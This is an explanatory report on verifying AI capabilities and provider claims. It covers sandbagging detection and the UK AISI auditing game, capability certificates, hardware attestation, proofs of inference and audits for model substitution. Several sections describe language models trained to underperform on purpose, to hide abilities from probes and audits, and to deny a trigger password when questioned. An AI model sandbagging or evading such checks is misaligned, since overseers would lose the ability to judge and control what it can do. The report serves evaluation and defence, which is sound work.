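A tester with access to a model's weights can try to disrupt the sandbagging. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to the weights in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. This normally makes a model perform worse, but it can considerably improve the performance of one that is sandbagging, probably because the noise interferes with the underperformance while leaving much of the underlying ability intact.

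The usual measure is the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) typically saw a ratio of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag. In models trained to sandbag, the ratio averaged only 1.09 on tasks where they held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, so a tester would have trouble drawing any conclusion from a ratio of 1.09. The method also takes many runs, which require a lot of compute for long tasks.

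In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) compared the internal states of small models when answering honestly and when sandbagging, and found a direction that separated the two. Resetting the state along this direction at a single layer while the model was answering recovered the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. This method failed on another type of sandbagging model, but replaying stored information from the password worked there.

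This is strong evidence that the ability was still present. But Tan and colleagues calculated the edit from 40 questions given to each model in both conditions. An auditor who suspects an unfamiliar system doesn't know how to make it answer honestly, so they can't make that comparison.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Researchers who know which models are sandbagging can easily overrate a method for finding them. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, therefore ran a blind trial in 2025. A red team prepared the models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

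A practice game used five simple models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The final game used five harder models. Cedar held back on many tasks, Oak held back only on hacking challenges, and Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking and noughts and crosses, though not every model took all of them.

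To make the answers checkable, the rules required that a password raise each sandbagger's score by at least ten percentage points on some test, proving that the ability was there. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from. Some models also had harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, so the blue team couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging. The team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be benign.

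In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could study the models' outputs and internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking | 93% | 49% |
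| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would average 2.5 correct. After the first phase, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The team's stated probabilities of sandbagging are probably more extreme than its real views, because winning required giving at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every benign model.

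The blue team wrongly concluded that Yew was hiding its abilities. Yew was a copy of the small trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to do better, so ordinary errors, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. A relying party could make the same mistake if a provider's advertisement exaggerates what its system can do.

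The next table summarises the main methods. The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Access needed | Sandbagging models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and some signs in Oak | Frequent |
| Trying different prompts | Outputs | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, but helped Cedar little | Some benign models improved as much or more |
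| Deception probes | Internal activity | Scored high on Cedar across many tests, but failed on Oak | Harmless habits set them off |
| Adding noise | Weights | Small, inconsistent gains | Similar gains without sandbagging |
| Training on one example from the same test | Training | Restored full ability in both | Some benign models also improved |
| Training on a different test | Training | Worked on Cedar but not Oak | The trusted model also improved |
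| Training not to refuse requests | Training | No improvement | No gains in benign models |

Deception probes are simple classifiers that look for patterns associated with dishonest statements in a model's internal activity. They gave the best evidence against Cedar in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on it. The team couldn't cleanly separate the effect of double negatives from that of real deception, and Maple's scores looked high partly because the team had compared them with a poor set of ordinary conversations.

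Asking the models to confess didn't help. A later study, *Did you lie?* (2026), put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Cedar denied having a password. Llama-3.1-8B, which the blue team had used as its trusted benign reference, falsely admitted to six of the 11 behaviours.

Training on a single example worked far better. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the version that improved most. This revealed Cedar's full ability. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking challenges, so it missed Oak. When the researchers later tried it on those challenges, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

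However, the size of such a gain can be misleading. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35 points weren't hidden ability as the game defined it. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained ten points on the science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

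Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, because removal works even if the tester can't tell whether a gain came from hidden ability or from better preparation. They recommend that developers investigate training models on examples from a dangerous-ability test before relying on the result. They also want more work on making this training hard to resist, and on probes as a backup. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

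The game included only ten models and one blue team, so its results can't establish a general success rate for any method. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, and both had learned a fixed habit of underperforming. A system that decides to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might cooperate during training and underperform elsewhere.

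Training also has practical limits. Outside testers often can't train a provider's model, and for some open-ended tasks, nobody can write perfect examples to train on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, could replace the examples if someone can judge the results. But it can't reinforce successes the model never produces, so it could fail on a model that consistently underperforms.

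### What to do with a low score

A firm should read a low score as "ability not shown". When deciding whether to hire the system, that is enough to reject it, whatever the reason for the score. When the score determines how much work the provider gets or how closely the firm supervises the system, the firm should also compare the score with results on ordinary jobs.

An overseer who needs to rule out an ability should first improve the prompts and tools, then have someone train a copy of the system on examples of the same task and test it again. If the ability is dangerous, both steps should be done in a sandbox. The overseer should use the highest score from these attempts, even if some of the gain came from the training. This may overstate what the original system can do, but in a safety decision, overestimating an ability is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

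After repeated failures, there was still a 7.9% chance that the summariser could break into the store. If training would expose nine out of ten systems that hide this ability, a failure after training lowers the chance to just under 1%. If the provider won't allow training, the firm should plan as though the summariser can break in, and run it with no connection to the store.

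## Using certificates of capability from third parties

Few clients can run all of these tests themselves, but a capability certificate lets one issuer test a provider for many clients. If 51 clients each gave a provider 59 tasks, a perfect score on one client's tasks would support 95% reliability. For the same money, one issuer could give the provider 3,009 tasks, and a perfect score would support 99.9%. But every client would then depend on the issuer's honesty and its choice of tasks.

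### What a useful certificate contains

Mittal gives an example of a claim specific enough to check. The summariser's provider would list a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark, along with the benchmark's size and date. It would also list the version tested, a warning that accuracy falls on inputs longer than about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), and an expiry date 30 days away. Mittal considers the evidence behind the figure the most important part, since anyone can inflate an unsupported number.

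A certificate adds a third party that ran the test and signs the result. An invented one for the summariser might look like this.

| Field | Example | What the client can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.2, with hashes (digital fingerprints) of its model, prompts and tools | Whether the provider has changed the system since |
| Test and date | English supply contracts, set 4, 12 October 2026 | Whether the test resembles the client's work |
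| Sample and score | 188 right out of 200 (94%) | How much evidence the percentage rests on |
| Uncertainty | 90% to 97%, at 95% confidence | How low the true rate could plausibly be |
| Conditions | Up to 50 pages, one attempt each, a lawyer marks the answers | Whether the system had help it won't have on the job |
| Expiry | 10 January 2027 | When to stop relying on the result |
| Issuer and signature | The examiner's name and a signature from its key | Who is answerable for the result |

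A score of 47 out of 50 is also 94%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. If an undetected error cost the planner 600 instead of 400, the planner would need a provider that is right at least 86% of the time, and only the larger test would show that this provider is.

As with a signed agent card, the signature shows only who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, so it would be just as valid if the issuer had made up the 94%.

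Schrock (2026), in *Portable Agent Qualification Statements for Consequential Actions*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse in a signed certificate. The first is an observation, such as that the summariser got 188 of 200 contracts right. The second is a qualification, that those results meet one relying party's requirements for one kind of job. The third is authorization, the decision to let the system carry out a specific action now. Under Schrock's rules, software must not treat one of these claims as another, so a planner that accepts the certificate still has to decide whether to send this client's contract.

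Schrock's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It dates from July 2026 and will expire on 28 January 2027 unless someone updates it. No IETF working group has adopted it, and the only implementation it lists comes from Schrock's own team.

### Signed lists of abilities

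Two older IETF drafts extend the Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for signed statements about a device or its software. One of them, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), proposes a field for an agent's capabilities. The draft's example lists planning methods, language models and tools, including web access and running code. A certifying authority can endorse the list, but the example endorsement has only an issuer's name, a certificate type and a signature. Neither example includes a test, a score or a sample size. Another field could hold the result of a challenge, but the draft doesn't define what such a result must contain. A valid token would therefore prove who signed the list without showing that the agent can do anything on it. The draft expired in December 2025, and no replacement is listed.

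*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) criticises "abstract capabilities" and concentrates on facts that a computer can measure. The token's fields include hashes of the model's weights and of the policy on what data the agent may take in. Together with hardware evidence, the token can prove which model a provider has loaded. The draft has a "capabilities" field, but it holds only text labels such as "slice-optimization", a job in managing mobile networks. This version of the draft expired on 27 August 2026.

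The Agent Name Service, an open project for naming and finding agents, verifies identity but not ability. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* explains that the service combines domain names, certificates and a public log so that an agent can verify who it is dealing with. The specifications are still drafts. The service could help a planner confirm that a certificate belongs to the agent at a given address, but not that the agent summarises carefully.

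### Certificates that report a test

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, put a benchmark score inside the certificate. In their design, the agent's controller first registers an identifier and its keys on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The agent then sends its claims to an issuer, which checks them one at a time. The issuer confirms who controls the agent, looks for a hidden statistical mark in the agent's text to identify the underlying model, calls each tool the agent claims to have, and runs standard benchmarks in the agent's field.

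The paper's sample certificate gives a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, with the benchmark's version and a link to the full report. It also gives four component scores: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools on a shopping site, 0.68 for operating a computer and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall score is their average, so a client that wants an agent to operate a computer should look at the 0.68. The certificate doesn't include the number of tasks or a margin of error. If 0.82 is the share of tasks passed, a result of 41 out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 69% to 90%, while 820 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 80% to 84%.

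The sample also includes a hash of the test data, which would let a client confirm that it has the same tasks as the issuer. The visible digits match the hash of an empty file, so this is presumably a placeholder, but software that checked only the signature would accept it.

When another agent wants to rely on the certificate, it sends the holder a random number to sign, which stops an impostor from reusing an old reply. It then checks that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, that the certificate belongs to the holder, and that it hasn't expired. Xu and colleagues add a readiness probe, a small task that the holder must complete within a time limit. In their example, the holder must summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and compute a hash of the text with another. A correct hash is good evidence that the holder is running and can use the hashing tool. The summary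 can't be checked against an exact answer, so the probe would not catch the contract summariser swapping the parties.

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry for agents and their tools that requires a test before it lists anything as verified. An agent's creator submits a signed description of the agent, along with the conditions its output must meet. The agent then carries out a task inside a protected part of a computer, and randomly chosen verifiers compare the record of the run with the conditions. Each verifier must have put down money that it can lose for misconduct. If the verifiers agree, a receipt goes on a blockchain.

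A valid receipt proves that the agent met the stated conditions in that run. The weakness is that the agent's creator chooses the conditions. If the summariser's creator required only that the output name two parties and an amount, honest, randomly chosen verifiers would all be right to approve a summary that swapped the parties.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public blockchain registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent validation. The Ethereum proposal is formally still a draft. To request validation, an agent's owner names a validator and links to a piece of work. The validator then posts a number from 0 to 100. The link to evidence is optional. An entry therefore proves only that a validator chosen by the owner gave that number to work the owner also chose. *ERC-8004* states that the protocol "cannot cryptographically guarantee that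 advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004 on three blockchains. They too found no confirmed public deployment of the standard's validation registry up to 13 May 2026, although more than 170,000 agents had registered identities. Only 3% to 15% of those agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with at least one address where a client could reach a service. The feedback registry is no substitute for independent tests, because Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers there as coordinated fake accounts.

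### When the system changes

A certificate can mislead a client if the provider has replaced the model or added a tool since it was issued. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that stop working when an agent's tools change. The issuer combines every tool's name, version, code hash and permissions into a single hash and puts it in the certificate. Each time the agent requests access, the verifier recalculates the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if it doesn't match the one in the certificate. For example, an agent certified to write and test code would lose access if it installed a web browser from a plugin marketplace. New conversations and stored preferences don't affect the hash, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

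The method is weaker for closed-source tools because their code isn't available, so the hash covers only the public description of the tool's name, version and interface. A vendor could rewrite the tool without changing this description, and the certificate would remain valid. Zhou's certificate also contains no test results, so it proves which tools an agent has but not how well it uses them.

Schrock ties test results to the whole configuration, including the code, model, prompt, tools and test environment. If the provider identifies the model only by a name it can later reassign to a different model, the verifier has to treat the system's identity as undetermined. Any change to the configuration requires a new qualification, unless the relying party's policy already allowed that exact change.

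This is strict for agents that change often. A provider that edits its prompt every week would need a new 200-contract test every week, and a lawyer to mark it. The planner could allow minor edits in advance, but it would have to guess which edits are minor, because even a short change to a prompt can alter an agent's results.

### Trusting the issuer

A planner that can't judge the summariser may be no better at judging the company that certified it. Mittal takes this objection seriously because attackers have compromised some of the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' identities. Xu and colleagues don't answer the objection in AgentDID because they assume that issuers act correctly. Mittal proposes making issuers easier to check and giving them more to lose by being dishonest.

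An issuer can publish a reproducible transcript containing the test, its random settings and every answer. A checker can then rerun a random sample instead of the whole test. If 59 randomly chosen answers all match when rerun, it is unlikely that the issuer invented more than 5% of the transcript, by the same formula as for 59 straight passes. Zhou proves a bound of the same form for replaying an agent's recorded work.

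An honest transcript may still not match exactly, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency varied by a factor of 5.8. For a less consistent model, the checker has to compare overall scores, which takes more tasks.

Published tasks can also leak into training data, but if the issuer keeps the tasks private, nobody else can repeat the test. The issuer could publish a hash of the tasks beforehand and release the tasks themselves when the certificate expires. This would show that it hadn't swapped any, but too late for clients who had already relied on the result, and the provider may have retired the tested version by then.

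A public log of every certificate makes fabrication easier to discover. Certificate Transparency did this for the web with public logs that let outsiders find certificates an authority should never have issued. For AI systems, the log also needs to include tests that went badly. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100. If its provider pays for ten separate tests and shows clients only the best result, the chance rises to 45%, even if every issuer is honest. Schrock's rules would invalidate a certificate that left out a failed task, but they wouldn't reveal a test that nobody reported. To prevent providers from hiding tests, issuers would have to log each one before it begins.

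A client can't detect a biased choice of tasks from a transcript or a log. Suppose the summariser is right on 98% of short contracts and 70% of long ones. If 90% of the test contracts are short, its expected score is 95.2%. The expected score would be 84% for a client whose contracts are half short and half long. With the earlier payoffs of 100 and −400, a client with only long contracts would lose an average of 50 per contract. Everything in the certificate would still be true, and anyone who repeated the test would get about the same score.

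Mittal also suggests that issuers post a bond, which a harmed client receives if a repeated test shows that the issuer inflated a score. The bond protects clients only if someone can repeat the test and prove that the score was inflated, so it adds little when the tasks are private or when the score is accurate but the tasks are unrepresentative.

Clients can catch some of these problems by comparing certified scores with their own results. Suppose an issuer certifies that a system summarises contracts correctly 95% of the time, and a lawyer later checks 50 of its summaries. If the certificate is right, there is less than a 4% chance of finding six or more errors. If the real rate is 85%, the chance is 78%. This works even when the issuer's test is private, because the client doesn't need to see it. A shortfall doesn't prove dishonesty, since the client's contracts may be harder to summarise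 than the issuer's. Either way, the client should discount the score on that issuer's next certificate for similar work.

A provider and an issuer that collude can profit until clients have enough results to detect it. The risk is greater when the provider chooses and pays the issuer, or when the issuer gains from certifying more agents. The platform behind TessIndex, for instance, would also let creators launch tradable tokens for their agent projects. Certificates from several issuers help only if the issuers work independently. Issuers that use the same tasks or the same AI judge will share mistakes.

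Some abilities take too long to test again. An issuer would need about 21 months to collect 59 results, one after another, on projects the size of Claude's 11-day Bun translation, and by then the model would be obsolete. Mittal accepts that in such cases the client has little more than the issuer's word to rely on.

Mittal's final reply is that certificates are optional. A client that trusts no issuer can still set its own challenges, so the only harm from a corrupt issuer is that the client has to do its own testing. This holds for a planner that has a lawyer available to mark the answers, but not for a client that turned to certificates because it couldn't test providers. Any client may also act on bad summaries before it discovers the problem.

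### Accepting a certificate

The planner should decide what it needs before looking at any certificate. Schrock requires the relying party to set its own list of accepted issuers, its requirements and its limits on age, because a dishonest provider could supply convenient versions of all three. The checks could then go in this order, using the certificate in the table above:

1. **The issuer.** It must already be on the planner's list. The planner's operator should find out who paid for the test, who chose the contracts and how the issuer's earlier certificates turned out.
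2. **The signature and status.** The signature must be valid, the certificate must not have passed its expiry date of 10 January 2027, and a current status record must show that the issuer hasn't withdrawn it.
3. **The full results.** The planner needs all 200 results, including the 12 failures, and any other tests of version 3.2 in the issuer's log.
4. **The system.** The model, prompts and tools now running must match the hashes in the certificate. If the provider can't show this, the certificate may describe a different system.
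5. **The work.** The test covered English supply contracts of up to 50 pages, but the planner's contracts run to 200.
6. **The score.** The low end of the range is 90%, well above the planner's break-even point of 80%. Even at 90%, each summary is worth 50 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400).
7. **A few challenges.** A system that is right 94% of the time gets at least four out of five right 97% of the time, so two failures in five would be a good reason to doubt the certificate.

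Schrock's rule is to treat the result as undetermined and refuse to rely on it if any required information is missing or out of date, so a provider can't benefit by leaving out an awkward field.

If everything else is in order, the planner can use the certificate for contracts of up to 50 pages and have a lawyer check a sample of the summaries as the work comes in. The certificate provides no direct evidence about longer contracts, so the planner has to set its own challenges for those.

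## Confirming that the tested system is the one at work

A test result describes only the system that answered the test. The provider may have since switched to a cheaper model, edited the prompt or added a tool. It may also have sent the test questions to a stronger system than the one it normally uses. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites two field studies from 2026 that documented deceptive claims about models and opaque routing among commercial services that sell model access.

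A provider can send only some jobs to a cheap model and bill all of them at the full price. Suppose the contract summariser is right 95% of the time with the advertised model and 55% of the time with the cheap one. With the earlier payoffs of 100 for a correct summary and −400 for an undetected error, the advertised model is worth 75 per contract to the planner. If the provider diverts 10% of the contracts to the cheap model, the average value falls to 55, and at 25% it falls to 25. Above 37.5%, the planner loses money on average. No single summary would reveal the diversion, because the advertised model also makes mistakes.

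Asking the system what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models gave only their model family and developer, and answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to pose as Meta's Llama usually made other models give a false name.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on a chip with a built-in private key that nobody, including the provider, should be able to extract. The procedure has six steps:

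1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software before running it. In Messous's design, the chip measures the protected environment, which then measures the agent's model and policy files, so the agent never reports its own hash.
2. The planner sends a fresh random number to rule out an old report.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number.
4. The planner checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
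5. The planner compares the hashes with those of the version that passed the test.
6. The planner encrypts the contract with a key that the protected software created and included in the signed report. Otherwise the provider could obtain a genuine report from one machine and do the work on another.

The protection slows a busy service only slightly. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%.

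Step 5 needs a trustworthy hash of the tested version. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside the protected hardware, which lets an auditor verify the result without seeing the developer's model. The planner could then compare the hashes from the test with the hashes from the job.

The provider usually keeps the machine in its own building, so physical attacks are a serious gap. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's white paper on the H100 puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. *Attestable Audits* also acknowledges that its guarantees depend on the hardware makers.

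Attestation also covers only what the hardware measures. If the protected program downloads its prompt from a website or sends each contract to a model elsewhere, its hash stays the same whatever comes back, so someone has to read the program to check that it does neither. For a closed model behind an online service, Messous's format lets the agent supply the model's name and an endorsement from its provider instead of a hash. Zhou points out that an agent on attested hardware can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing, so the planner has to check the tool list separately.

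Even a flawless report has nothing to do with quality, so a careless summariser can pass all six steps.

### Proofs that a particular model produced the answer

A provider can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer. It publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights, and supplies with each answer a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. The client can check the proof with ordinary software and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The proof is called zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond that fact, which keeps the weights secret.

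*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score on public data. The main obstacle was computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) found that zkLLM, another system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

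Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented Sable and compared it with FlashProve. The overhead for FlashProve in the table comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

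| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | About 32 billion parameters | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Cost compared with running the model normally | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| What a proof covers | Every token, the random choices and where the reply stops | One token by default |
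| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Checking that proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. The longest sequence Solberg tested was 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words, so a user would have to split a 200-page contract into pieces. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

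FlashProve can keep the weights secret but proves less about the reply. Its optional setting checks every token, though against a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choices a model makes while writing, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as complete. A contract summary could therefore pass without its last paragraph, which might contain the liability cap.

Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because floating-point results vary slightly between machines. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals, so the difference may not matter much in practice. The planner should still test the whole-number version, since that is the one the proofs cover. *FlashProve-Next*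 (Song, 2026) describes a way to avoid this problem by proving replies from an unmodified service, including its hidden prompt. The checking program verifies an 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds.

A proof can also cover a model's score. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that a committed model meets a stated objective on data the auditor chose. Producing the proof took 41–59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. The benchmark used synthetic numbers as inputs, so it measures how long the proofs take, not any real model's ability.

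Verification is faster if the client accepts less than certainty. In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the provider commits to all intermediate values of a computation, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check takes 12.4 milliseconds. One check can miss a false computation, but repeated queries raise the chance of catching it.

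A planner can apply the same idea to whole jobs by waiting until the work has arrived, then asking for full proofs of a few jobs chosen at random. If the provider sent 30 of 300 contracts to a cheap model, a planner who demanded proofs for 30 random contracts would catch the substitution about 96% of the time. The proofs would have to cover the entire reply, as Sable's do.

None of this shows what happened outside the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems prove only a single run of a language model, so a provider could still invent the results of the tools it hosts. The proof might correctly show that the committed model wrote the summary from the text it received, even if the provider's document reader had dropped half the contract.

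### Comparing the service with a trusted copy

A client can investigate without the provider's help if it has a copy of the model that it trusts. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, asks whether two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. The client sends the same prompts to the service and to the copy, then measures how similar the replies are, for instance by counting the positions where two replies have the same token. It calculates:

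average similarity within the service's replies + average similarity within the copy's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The result should be close to zero if both sets of replies come from the same model. To decide whether a larger value could be due to chance, the client shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the client concludes that the distributions differ.

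Cai and colleagues tried this on quantised copies, which store a model's weights at lower precision and are cheaper to run. With smaller models, the test detected the swap less than 20% of the time, even when every reply came from the quantised copy. With a larger model, the detection rate was no higher than the test's 5% false-alarm rate when only a fifth of the replies came from the copy.

Such a swap may or may not matter to the client. Quantising a 70-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed its score on a general knowledge test (78.2% to 77.8%), but quantising the 8-billion version lowered its score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

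Honest services also complicate testing, because they run the same model with different settings. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the models, with randomness turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. A test that treats every difference as fraud would flag almost every service.

Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL for this situation. The client runs the claimed model over each reply from the service and gives the reply a score:

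z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the replies' scores together, so the client first finds the temperature (a setting for randomness) that brings the average score closest to zero. After this adjustment, a few replies from a substitute model still tend to look very odd. The client counts the replies that score above 3 and compares the count with what the claimed model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one experiment, more than five such replies in 200 were enough to flag the service.

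The next table shows how often the test in that experiment detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. The experiment used ordinary requests to services advertising Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 94% | 100% | 100% |
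| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. At that rate, a client that audited a service every week would expect three or four false alarms a year.

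The test detected the version of the previous release in the table's last row at most 7% of the time, even when that version answered a quarter of the requests. A provider that simply failed to upgrade could therefore go unnoticed.

The test can also flag a service that runs the right model. One service that openly adds its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The contract summariser almost certainly has its own prompt, so the planner would need a copy of the whole agent to make a fair comparison. API-TAIL also requires the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model the client could instead use equality testing to compare the service's replies with those from a provider it trusts, such as the model's developer.

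### When the provider forwards the test

A provider can defeat any check that it recognises. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sends the matches to the genuine model and sends everything else to a cheap one. Suppose the summariser's provider does this and recognises nine out of ten test contracts. With the two models from before, the summariser would score 91% on the test but get only 55% of the client's real contracts right.

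The planner can let the provider finish a batch of real jobs and then have a lawyer mark a random 20. This is better than making challenges look like ordinary work, because the provider can't give special treatment to jobs that nobody has chosen yet. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least 17 of the 20 right, while one that is right 55% of the time has a 0.5% chance.

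| Method | What it does about forwarding |
|---|---|
| Challenges | They mislead the planner if the provider can recognise them |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | It has the same weakness, though everyday prompts are harder to recognise than benchmark questions |
| Marking finished jobs at random | It measures the real work, whichever system did it |
| Remote attestation | It exposes a swap if the planner requires it for both the test and the job, and the software can't send work elsewhere |
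| Cryptographic proof | It exposes a swap if the test and the job use the same commitment |

A provider might also forward everything to another company's better system. The lawyer would find nothing wrong with the summaries, but the contracts would have gone to a company the client never approved. Of these methods, only attestation can address this, and only if the protected software can't send the contract out. A proof that the committed model wrote the summary doesn't stop the provider from copying the contract.

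### When to discard earlier evidence

How much a change matters depends on what the earlier evidence was for. If the provider gives the summariser an email tool, its accuracy on indemnification clauses may stay the same, but any earlier finding that it couldn't send a contract to an outsider is no longer valid. If the provider replaces the model, the accuracy results are no longer valid either. An overseer who relies on the system being unable to do something should therefore treat any added tool or permission as a reason to test again, even if a planner interested only in accuracy would not.

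With attestation, the planner sees a change as soon as a hash stops matching. Messous's default is to reject the whole agent if any component fails the comparison, unless the relying party's policy marks that component as non-critical.

Without attestation, the planner has to assume that its test results become less reliable over time. If a provider changes its system at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance of at least one change is 28% within 30 days and 63% within 90. A 30-day expiry date, as in Mittal's example, would then be fairly reasonable, but a 90-day one would be rather optimistic. The planner should also retest when the type of its contracts changes, or when the service suddenly becomes much cheaper or faster.

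Random repeat tests can catch a change between those dates. Suppose the lawyer marks 20 finished contracts each month and the planner investigates if fewer than 17 are right. If the summariser's accuracy drops from 95% to 55%, the first check will almost certainly reveal it. If it drops to 80%, the chance of detection is 59% in the first month and 93% within three months. Even if accuracy stays at 95%, there is about a 17.5% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a bad month should lead to a longer test rather than to immediately dropping the summariser. The test dates should be unpredictable, because otherwise the provider could run its best model on those days.

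A client that lacks the model's weights can still save a set of the service's replies on the day of the test and later run an equality test against new replies to the same prompts. A difference suggests that something has changed, perhaps only a setting. Matching replies don't show that the provider was honest on the day of the test.

### Records of outputs and delegation

When a summary turns out to be wrong, the client may need to find out which agent delivered it and who delegated the work to that agent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes signed records for this. The software that hosts an agent hashes each output and signs the hash along with the time, the provider's name and a reference to the agent that delegated the work. The language model never holds the signing key, so a malicious instruction in a contract can't make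 the model sign something else.

When one company's agent delegates a job to another's, both sides have to sign the record. If only the receiving agent had to sign, a thief who stole a summarising agent's key could create a valid record claiming that a well-known law firm had delegated the job to it. Requiring both signatures makes that record invalid, because the law firm never signed it. The drawback is that the delegating side must be online, and the job stops if it refuses to sign or doesn't answer in time.

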